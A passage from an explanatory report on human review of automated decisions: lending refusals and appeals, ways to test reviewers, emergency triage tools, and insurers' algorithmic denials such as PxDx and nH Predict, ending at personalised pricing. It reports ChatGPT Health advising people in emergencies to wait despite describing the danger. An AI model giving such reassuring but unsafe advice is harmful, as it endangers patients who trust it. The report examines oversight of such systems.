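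The EDPS also wants reviewers to have "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to protect the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with welfare recipients' declared incomes between 2016 and 2019, shows why this is difficult. Staff had the power to stop wrong debt notices, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a hypothetical intermediary that handles insurance claims and tells its assessors not to decide in the customer's favour too often. Even with enough time and training, these assessors might not protect the customer.

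### How many reviewers the lender needs

A reviewer who can spend six hours of the working day reading files has 54 seconds for each of the example lender's 400 daily refusals. Spending six minutes on each file would take 40 hours a day and need about seven reviewers. Six minutes is enough to compare the file with a bank statement already attached, but not to contact the applicant and consider the answer. At 20 minutes per file, the lender would need about 22 reviewers.

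At least 95% of this effort would be spent on refusals that were correct. Where the law allows it, the lender can instead admit that software makes the decisions and provide the required safeguards, a choice the ICO expressly leaves to employers. This costs less than employing seven reviewers and, if the safeguards work, may be no worse for applicants than a 54-second human review.

The ICO's draft could weaken those safeguards by suggesting that software may not be making a decision at all when it simply applies a rule that a person set in advance. Its example is a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A lender might argue that refusing anyone with debt payments at 40% of income is the same kind of rule, and that people refused under it have no right to human intervention. The argument seems weak, because the rule evaluates each applicant's finances and the ICO counts automatic refusal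 of credit as a significant decision. But it would be better if the final guidance settled the point.

### The errors that appeals don't reach

Suppose that 5% of the 20 people wrongly refused each day appeal, and that 60% of those who appeal win. One person would appeal each day, and the lender would correct 219 of its 7,300 wrong refusals a year. Better letters would help, but even if a quarter of the 20 appealed, only three a day would get their loans.

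The lender therefore has to look for errors itself, and it is most likely to find them near the cut-off. In the three-input model with a cut-off of 2.2 points, a missed payment lowers the score by 0.7 points. Anyone refused solely because of one false missed payment must score between 1.5 and 2.2, an estimated 82% to 90% chance of repayment. If people review that band before the refusals go out, they will see every case of this kind. A larger error can push someone far below the band. If someone mistyped an income of 45,000 as 4,500, the applicant would lose 1.6 points on income alone. An automatic check for implausible values would find that error more cheaply than a reviewer could.

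Random audits cover the remaining refusals. The table shows one possible combination of review, audits and appeals for the lender, at 20 minutes per file. It assumes that 100 of the 400 refusals fall just below the cut-off, including 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and that reviewers and auditors catch half of the wrong refusals they check. The lender audits one in ten of the remaining refusals, and 5% of the people still refused appeal.

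| Check | Files a day | Staff hours | Wrong refusals among them | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review near the cut-off, before the notice | 100 | 33 | 12 | 6 |
| Random audit of the other refusals | 30 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Appeals | 20 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The three checks would take about 50 hours a day, or just over eight reviewers, and correct about seven of the 20 errors. Reading every refusal for six minutes and also handling appeals would take about 47 hours. Which plan is better depends on how many errors reviewers miss when rushed, which the lender would have to measure.

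Concentrating on borderline cases also limits the damage from mistaken overrides. If reviewers overturn 5% of the correct refusals they see, they would wrongly approve about four people in the band, compared with 19 if they read all 400 files. Those four would be close to the cut-off, so the lender would lose less on them than on applicants with much lower scores.

The audit corrects very few refusals, but it should reveal patterns. In a year it would cover almost 11,000 files and find roughly 150 errors. If 50 of these involved the same credit bureau, the lender would know where to look for more. The EDPS mentions 10% as an example of a sampling rate, but warns that sampling finds errors after the decision has taken effect and can miss a fault that affects a small group. It therefore recommends larger samples of risky or uncertain decisions, as well as samples that represent different groups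 of people. Audits also don't satisfy the right to human intervention because, as the ICO explains, that right belongs to the applicant, while the company decides whether to do a spot check.

A reviewer who reads an applicant's file may find wrong data, but can rarely tell when the model has misjudged someone whose data are right. To find such errors, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. The lender would lose some money on defaults, but this is about the only direct way to learn whether the cut-off is turning away people who would repay.

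### How to tell whether reviewers are any good

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that helps police assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, but a high rate of agreement doesn't prove it. In the lending example, 5% of refusals are wrong, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would agree with the software 95% of the time, as would one who overturned 20 refusals a day at random.

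A high override rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that reviewers are alert, that they are following their own preferences, or that the system is poor. The EDPS checklist adopts Green's view that an organisation should fix a system that needs frequent overrides. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right. For example, a sudden fall after a lender introduces a daily quota would be worth investigating.

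Planted cases are more informative, because the lender knows the right answer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "mystery shopping", where an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or wrong results and checks whether its reviewers notice. Airports do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them.

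Suppose the lender gives a reviewer 20 planted wrong refusals in a month and the reviewer catches 12, or 60%. With so few cases, the reviewer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so results for the whole team would be more reliable than a ranking of individuals. The lender also has to count correct refusals that reviewers overturn, because otherwise a reviewer who approved everybody would get a perfect score. Planted files should resemble real errors, such as those found through past appeals, because an obviously absurd file tests very little. The lender could also give some reviewers six minutes and others 20 to find out how much the extra time improves accuracy.

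Tests like these can make reviewers anxious, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring may discourage them from challenging the algorithm. A lender that used the results to set bonuses might reproduce the Polish problem.

Another method is to have a second person decide some of the same cases without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's. The EDPS checklist recommends that at least two people independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Doing this for every file would double the number of reviewers, but a sample is affordable. The rate of agreement needs correcting for chance. If each reviewer upholds 95% of refusals, two reviewers who paid no attention would still agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Statisticians use a measure called Cohen's kappa to allow for this:

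κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agreed in 93% of cases, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.26 would be poor despite the 93% figure. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove that the reviewers were right, because two people who both lack the bank statement will wrongly agree that the payment was late.

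The reversal rate on appeal is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because it depends on who appeals. Suppose the lender's appeal reviewers never reverse a correct refusal. If 5% of the 400 refused applicants appeal, and rightly and wrongly refused people are equally likely to do so, an average of 0.6 of the 20 appeals succeed, a reversal rate of 3%. If only wrongly refused people appeal, the rate is 60%. The original decisions look excellent in the first case and very poor in the second, although the lender's model is equally good in both. The reversal rate becomes useful when the lender also knows how many people appeal and what the random audits find.

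### An appeal from start to finish

The example applicant has a false missed payment on file and needs the loan for a deposit on a flat. The appeal begins with the notice, which has to show the applicant that there is something to appeal and how to do it. When companies communicate a decision, the ICO expects them to explain the right to challenge it, the factors that contributed to it, and whether data from another organisation influenced it. A notice like Uber's, which accuses someone of fraud and calls the decision final, is likely to discourage an appeal.

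The applicant then needs the data behind the decision. If the applicant has to file a formal access request, the lender has a month to answer, and the appeal may take another month. A lender that encloses the data with the refusal, or shows it in the applicant's online account, saves the first month at almost no cost. The ICO recommends a system that records the key points in the decision, which would let the lender provide the data automatically.

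Next the applicant gives their side. The ICO wants people to be able to quickly and easily add information that the company missed. A reply to the refusal letter with the bank statement attached should be enough. Some people will need to do this by telephone or with someone's help. The lender should accept explanations, such as a week in hospital, as well as corrections.

Someone who did not handle the original refusal should then decide the case. The ICO wants this reviewer to have the original data and to consider the new evidence. A sensible order is to check the disputed payment first, then rerun the model with the corrected record, and then consider anything the model can't take into account. A reviewer who starts with the old score and looks for a reason to change it will tend to leave it unchanged.

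The lender should give reasons for its answer whether or not the applicant succeeds. If it rejects the applicant, it should explain which evidence the reviewer accepted, why that wasn't enough and what would still have to change. Writing this takes a few minutes and is hard to do without having read the file. The written reasons also give an outside body something to examine.

The law gives the lender at least a month to answer an appeal, and by then the applicant may have lost the flat. An appeal takes only about 20 minutes of work, so the lender could promise an answer within five working days when the applicant has sent documentary evidence.

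If the lender still refuses, the applicant needs an outside body to complain to. The data protection regulator can investigate how the lender used the applicant's data, and a court can enforce the law, but neither is quick. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service examines complaints about lenders free of charge. It can consider whether the lender treated the customer fairly, but it generally lets the lender decide whom to lend to. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive also requires member states to provide out-of-court procedures for resolving disputes. An outside body is useful even to people who never contact it, because the lender's reviewers will probably take more care if they know that an outsider may read the file.

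### What real review costs, and whom it may hurt

To keep eight reviewers on duty every day of the year, the lender needs about 13 on the payroll, allowing for weekends and holidays. If each costs 50,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is 650,000. The lender makes 600 loans a day, or 219,000 a year, so review adds about 3 to the cost of each. That is trivial on a loan of 5,000 but could be most of the profit on a loan of 100, so a lender making loans that small might reasonably keep only the appeals and a smaller audit.

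A lender that counts only its own savings will spend too little on review. The ICO's impact assessment notes that when automated decisions go wrong, the people affected, rather than the company, often suffer most of the harm, such as delay and stress. When the lender wrongly refuses the example applicant, it loses a few weeks' interest, while the applicant loses a flat. This is the best argument for a legal duty to provide review, since competition alone won't make companies offer it to customers who don't know they were wronged.

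Reviewers with real discretion may also introduce new bias, as the experiments with banking and hiring professionals suggested. The review procedure itself can create some of it. If reviewers telephone only the applicants who seem promising, the others never get the same chance to explain themselves. Appeals favour people who write well, have spare time and expect institutions to listen to them. A lender could correct every error that customers appeal and still widen the gap between those people and everyone else.

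A few rules reduce the danger without removing the discretion that makes review worthwhile. Reviewers can ask everyone in the borderline band the same questions. The EDPS checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need. A separate team can compare override rates for people with similar scores but different sex or ethnic origin, if the lender may lawfully hold that data. Small differences will take months to detect, since reviewers overturn only about ten refusals a day. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that human bias can sometimes be a reason to prefer the algorithm. If a lender's reviewers are consistently biased, limiting them to correcting facts may be fairer.

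### AI on both sides of an appeal

Customers can now have AI write their complaints. On 11 November 2026, the ICO published guidance on requests for personal data prepared with AI. According to National Law Review's *New ICO Guidance on AI-Assisted SARs*, these requests are valid, companies have the usual month to respond, and they can't treat a request as complex merely because it is long or written by AI. The guidance covers access to data, but there seems to be no good reason to give an appeal less weight because a chatbot drafted it. AI may narrow the gap between customers who write well and those who don't.

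It will also produce more appeals. If half of the example lender's refused applicants appealed instead of 5%, the lender would receive about 200 appeals a day. Reviewing them would take 67 hours, which is a day's work for about 11 reviewers, and the lender would be tempted to let software read them first.

Software can reasonably match a bank statement to the disputed payment, flag missing documents and put urgent cases first. Sorting delays the appeals at the bottom, however, so the deadline should apply to every appeal. Summaries are riskier, because a reviewer who reads only a summary may never learn that the applicant mentioned a week in hospital. The lender would then have brought automation bias into the procedure meant to correct it. Reviewers should read the applicant's own words, and the planted cases should include appeals where the summary omits the decisive fact.

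Letting software reject appeals would defeat their purpose, because the applicant has a right to human intervention and would instead receive a second automated refusal. Letting it grant them is easier to defend, because an applicant who wins within minutes has little reason to want a human reviewer, and staff can spend their time on harder cases. The danger is fraud. The National Law Review article warns companies to look out for AI-generated identity documents and letters of authority, and a forged bank statement is no harder to make. A lender that automatically accepted uploaded statements would soon lend to forgers, so the software would first need to confirm the payment with the bank or the credit bureau, and pass the appeal to a person if it could not.

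## Who can overrule the machine in medical triage and health cover?

In an emergency department, a nurse can overrule the software's ranking of a patient within seconds. When someone at home asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital, nobody else sees the answer, so only that person can reject it. If a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, it usually decides the first appeal itself, and the patient may wait days or weeks for a decision.

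### Ranking patients in an emergency department

Many American hospitals sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Under-triage* puts a seriously ill patient too far down the queue, where they may get worse before a doctor sees them. *Over-triage* gives a bed to someone who could have waited and may delay the people behind them.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes a tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. Several of the researchers work for Danaher, a medical technology company. The tool uses what the nurse already records, such as the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaint. It estimates the chances of three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If either of the first two estimates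 passes a threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise the estimate for admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level with reasons in plain language, which the software derives from SHAP values, and can assign a different level.

After the hospitals introduced the tool, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 24% to 35%, and the median visit fell from 311 minutes to 292. This is good for patients only if those moved down could wait. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article reposted by Jikguard, describes an earlier study of the same tool, which found that nurses identified more of the patients who later needed critical care. But the researchers did not follow patients after they left the department. Nurses who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, while those who often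 disagreed did worse. The researchers warned that the nurses who agreed more may have been better nurses, who knew when to ignore the tool.

Nurses at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts worried that they would be blamed if they overrode a similar tool, called KATE. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that managers assured the nurses' union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding. Advisers in Poland's employment offices never had that assurance. Early on, a nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. A promise not to punish overrides has to cover cases like this too. The hospital says the accuracy of its triage scores has risen from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, though it was making other improvements at the same time.

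Nurses make many mistakes without software, so it is unfair to compare a tool with perfect triage. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which covered about 1,500 children, nurses chose the same triage level as a physician in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%. A hospital could therefore do much better or somewhat worse than its nurses depending on which chatbot it bought. epocrates, a clinical reference service, summarises a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues in which triage nurses correctly predicted 65% of hospital admissions and a model predicted 71%. Combining their predictions was no better than using the model alone. But nurses may still notice changes since the last set of readings, such as a patient turning grey.

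Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults and found an average AUC of 0.874. If one patient became critically ill and another did not, the models gave the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. The number of emergencies a hospital would miss also depends on the risk threshold it chooses, so Ashour and colleagues modelled the effect of using AI. Under their assumptions, it would prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and cause 45 to 120 extra false alarms, or roughly three or four for each miss avoided. Most hospitals would probably accept that exchange, though these are projections, not results from real departments.

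### What nurses overrule, and what they let through

Few of these studies report how often nurses departed from the tool. One count comes from a service in India run by the nonprofit Noora Health, whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families on WhatsApp, many about pregnancy and newborns. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the service identifies emergencies. A language model picks out the symptoms in a message, using a fixed list, and rules written by clinicians then determine whether the message is an emergency. For instance, a baby moving less than usual is an emergency from the second trimester, but not in the first. The nurse sees the result and can overrule it.

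Noora Health introduced the system in June 2026. By the time the paper was published, the system had handled 152,421 questions and flagged 28,535 as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags, about 5,100, as false alarms. In a separate test on 427 messages that clinicians had labelled, 38% of the flags were false. The test contained a different mix of messages, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that busy nurses let some false alarms stand.

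Missed emergencies are harder to count. In the same test, the system found 119 of 147 emergencies and missed 28. The version it replaced, which let a language model make the whole decision, found 83. The nurses have not reported more missed emergencies than before, but they cannot report an emergency that they overlook too. Jagga and colleagues treat the nurses' corrections as a noisy signal and plan to check them.

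The system's best feature is that a correction can help later patients. For example, it missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves without changing the language model, and they have added 48 rules so far.

### Advice with no clinician in between

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, in January 2026. About 40 million US adults use ChatGPT for health advice every day, according to OpenAI figures in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. A month after the launch, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine published a test of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine*. In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai, the health system the school belongs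 to, described the test as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a test of ChatGPT Health. Clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and researchers presented each in 16 versions, producing 960 answers. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency, but it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department.

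In one case described by DHInsights (2026), a patient had symptoms of early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health's explanation described the danger, but its advice was to wait. A loan evaluator might catch such a contradiction, as some did in Wang's experiment. Someone who is ill and frightened is less likely to notice it and may be reassured by an explanation that sounds knowledgeable.

Playing down the symptoms in a case also multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). A 10% chance of such a recommendation would rise to about 57%. This is worrying because people play down their symptoms, and relatives often do it for them. A nurse can ask another question or look at the patient. The test found no significant effect of race or gender.

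A few difficult cases could account for much of the 52% error rate, since each case appeared 16 times. Written cases also differ from real conversations, in which a patient might add something or ask again, and OpenAI may have changed the product since the test. But even an error rate several times lower would be serious with millions of users.

Dedicated symptom checkers have done better in some studies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and over-triage rates between 8% and 29%. The study with the lowest under-triage rate may have counted only errors that could cause harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools, although some were small.

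Only the patient can overrule this kind of advice, and patients often do. In one study in that review, 53% of the people the tool sent to emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may have been right to ignore a false alarm, but others may have been in danger. Laws on automated decisions offer little help because the software only gives advice and the patient makes the decision. The most practical safeguard is probably to pass doubtful cases to a nurse, as Noora Health does with all of them, but that would be expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users.

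### When an insurer refuses to pay

US insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment. It is most common in Medicare Advantage plans. The federal government pays private insurers to run these plans, which cover about half of the people on Medicare, its health programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Software can check the request against the coverage rules, and a clinician working for the insurer or a contractor then approves or refuses it.

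If the plan refuses, the patient or doctor can ask it to reconsider. A different doctor must then decide, within 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient and normally within 30 days otherwise. If the plan still refuses, the case goes to an outside reviewer. Patients who need a nursing facility usually wait in hospital in the meantime. Longer hospital stays increase the risk of infection, and late rehabilitation can leave people needing more care, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site.

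The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to review claims after treatment. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that PxDx checked each treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. The system sent mismatched claims to company doctors, who refused them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes per claim, the work would have taken 30,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 85 doctors over the two months.

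Cigna replied that PxDx sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that nobody went without care, because the treatment had already happened. PxDx does differ from prior authorisation in this way, but patients could still be left with the bill. It also seems to have needed only a list of matching codes, not AI, so a law that covered only AI might miss it. Cigna is still fighting a lawsuit over the system, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

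The same article describes the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate sued the company in November 2023.

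The dispute is mainly about whether anyone could depart from the prediction in practice. UnitedHealth has maintained that nH Predict only guides staff and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules. But according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the documents are accurate, staff had very little room to override the prediction, whatever their formal authority.

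In February 2025 the judge allowed the breach of contract claims to continue, ruling that federal Medicare law did not block the argument that UnitedHealth had broken its own promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how nH Predict was built and whether it was meant to replace doctors. By the autumn, the court had not decided whether the families could represent everyone affected. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

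### How many denials are wrong?

Lokken's complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the 90% figure covers about two denials in a thousand and is very weak evidence of how many of the others were wrong.

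The general relationship is simple. If a is the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of the remaining denials that would have been reversed on appeal, then the share of all denials that an appeal would reverse is

e = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Insurers report a and r, but nobody observes u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. That range sets the lowest and highest possible values of e. The table gives both values for the complaint and for two better sources. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, uses data that insurers must report to the government. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers'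 decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, at least partly, on appeal | Lowest possible e | Highest possible e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged in the complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
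| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

Even the lowest values matter. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, so 9.3% is about 380,000 requests that they refused and later approved. The highest values are implausible because patients and doctors presumably appeal the strongest cases.

A random sample of denials avoids this problem. In a 2022 review by the inspector general, doctors examined a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, according to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. With these figures, the formula gives a u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, of about 8%. The estimate is rough, because the doctors applied a somewhat different test from the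 one used in appeals and looked at a single week. But it suggests that the true error rate was well below the reversal rate and that many wrong denials still went unappealed. If 8% of the 3.6 million unappealed denials in 2024 were wrong, about 290,000 requests were wrongly refused and never corrected.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as doctors submitting incorrect information, and that care after a hospital stay is notoriously wasteful. KFF also accepts that missing documents could explain some reversals, and the inspector general acknowledges that its recent data can't show which denials were inappropriate. But the insurer could ask for a missing document before refusing, since the patient may otherwise spend another week in hospital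 while the doctor sends it.

Paperwork doesn't easily explain the differences between insurers either. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, with individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for nursing facilities, so the outcome depended mostly on whether the patient appealed. Perhaps nearly all of those denials were wrong, or perhaps the company approves almost anyone who appeals.

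NaviHealth decided half of the requests for nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves. In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the American Medical Association takes the inspector general's findings as confirmation of what physicians have complained about for years. Insurers reply that they are already cutting back on prior authorisation. The Better Medicare Alliance, which speaks for Medicare Advantage, says plans have dropped more than 15% of their prior authorisations in that market since 2024.

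### Rules for automated denials

Since the beginning of 2024, a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage plans from being stricter than traditional Medicare, according to KFF. Plans must also decide whether care is necessary from the individual's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, added that a plan may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but can't end care based on that prediction alone. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review a denial based on medical necessity. Lokken's care ended before this rule applied, which is partly why his estate relies on UnitedHealth's contractual promises.

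California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires insurers' software to consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and not only data about groups. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Other states have since passed similar laws. Maryland's resembles California's. Nebraska prohibits denials based only on an AI algorithm, and Texas prohibits automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must personally review any denial on grounds of medical necessity, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

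Arizona's wording most directly addresses a system like PxDx, because a licensed doctor signed each of Cigna's denials. An insurer with a licensed reviewer could claim to satisfy a law that only specifies who must make the decision. But none of these laws appears to set a minimum time for each review, so a regulator would still need the insurer's records to show that a doctor used independent judgment. The state laws also leave large gaps, because federal law mostly overrides them for Medicare Advantage plans and for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

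The federal non-discrimination rule covers hospitals as well as insurers, if they receive federal health funding. Since May 2025 it has required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which patient care decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. These tools include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Levin's triage tool uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to consider whether these lead to unfair rankings, though it could keep them if they help to identify sick patients. The rule doesn't entitle an individual patient to an explanation or a second look. The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, but it doesn't give patients a way to demand an override either.

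### Medicare's own experiment with AI

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS started a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, one private company in each state uses AI to help review requests for certain treatments. A doctor can skip the request, but the company will then review the claim before Medicare pays. WISeR excludes emergencies and treatments that would be risky to delay. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any recommendation not to pay.

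CMS has a reasonable case for checking some of these services. Medicare's average payment for a skin substitute, a product for treating severe wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the services WISeR covers.

The payment system is harder to defend. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they'll lose* (2026) explains that CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from denied claims, though CMS says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. A company therefore gains from a wrong denial that nobody challenges. Patients and doctors appealed only 6.4% of traditional Medicare's prior authorisation denials in 2022, so a penalty that depends on appeals would miss most errors. Regular checks of randomly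 chosen denials would be a better deterrent.

Cohere Health, the company reviewing requests in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* contrasts this with an estimate that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt. Both can be true if clinicians made all the refusals. But a clinician who sees only the requests that the software didn't approve already has a reason to suspect them, so automation bias could still affect the refusals. Planting test cases among those requests would show whether it does.

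The pilot has reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a research letter for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections, a common treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said the study couldn't show whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care.

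Some patients lost necessary care, at least for a time. One patient in Washington state told the Seattle Times that reversing a wrong denial took more than two months, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. CMS ordered Virtix Health, which handles reviews in that state, to submit a plan for correcting its slow reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and received about 1,800 pages. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that, according to these records, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans within three months of the launch.

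Doctors say the extra work has moved to them. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), Chris McMullen, who treats spinal pain at the University of Washington, complains of "blanket denials" and patients "left waiting in pain". In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted to stop CMS from spending federal money on WISeR, according to *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (National Law Review, 2026), but both chambers of Congress would have to approve the ban and the president would have to sign it. More than 60 members of Congress have separately asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December.

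## What explanation and challenge are owed for a personalised price?

A shopper who pays 110 for groceries that another customer gets for 95 usually never finds out, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment learns of the refusal. Lawmakers have mostly responded by making companies disclose that a price is personalised or by banning such prices for certain goods. Few laws require a company to explain the price, and almost none let the shopper ask a person to reconsider it.

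### Why customers pay different prices

With *demand pricing*, a company changes the price for everyone as demand rises or falls, as ride-hailing apps do. *Risk-based pricing* reflects what a particular customer is likely to cost the company. A lender charges more interest to someone who seems more likely to default, and a car insurer charges more to someone who has caused accidents. *Willingness-to-pay pricing* reflects how much the company thinks a particular customer will accept. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term also used in many of the American laws against it.

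Customers can't always tell which kind of price they are paying. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New York City's council has cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who alleged that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. A passenger would probably have taken the higher price for an ordinary surge.

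### How a shop sets an individual price

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began studying personalised prices in July 2024 and published its staff's first findings less than six months later (FTC, 2025). The information came from six companies that provide pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and the consultancy McKinsey, according to *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

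MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025) lists some of the data that FTC staff found companies could use to personalise prices, such as a shopper's precise location, browser history, mouse movements and products left in an online cart.

The shop then estimates the shopper's price sensitivity, meaning how much less likely they are to buy as the price rises. Software can learn this from past purchases, or by showing different prices to similar people and recording who buys. Finally, the shop picks the price with the highest expected profit:

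expected profit = (price − cost) × probability of purchase

Suppose two shoppers, Anna and Ben, want the same basket of groceries, which costs the shop 80. Anna often abandons her cart and lives near a rival supermarket. Ben has never abandoned a cart, and no other supermarket delivers to his address.

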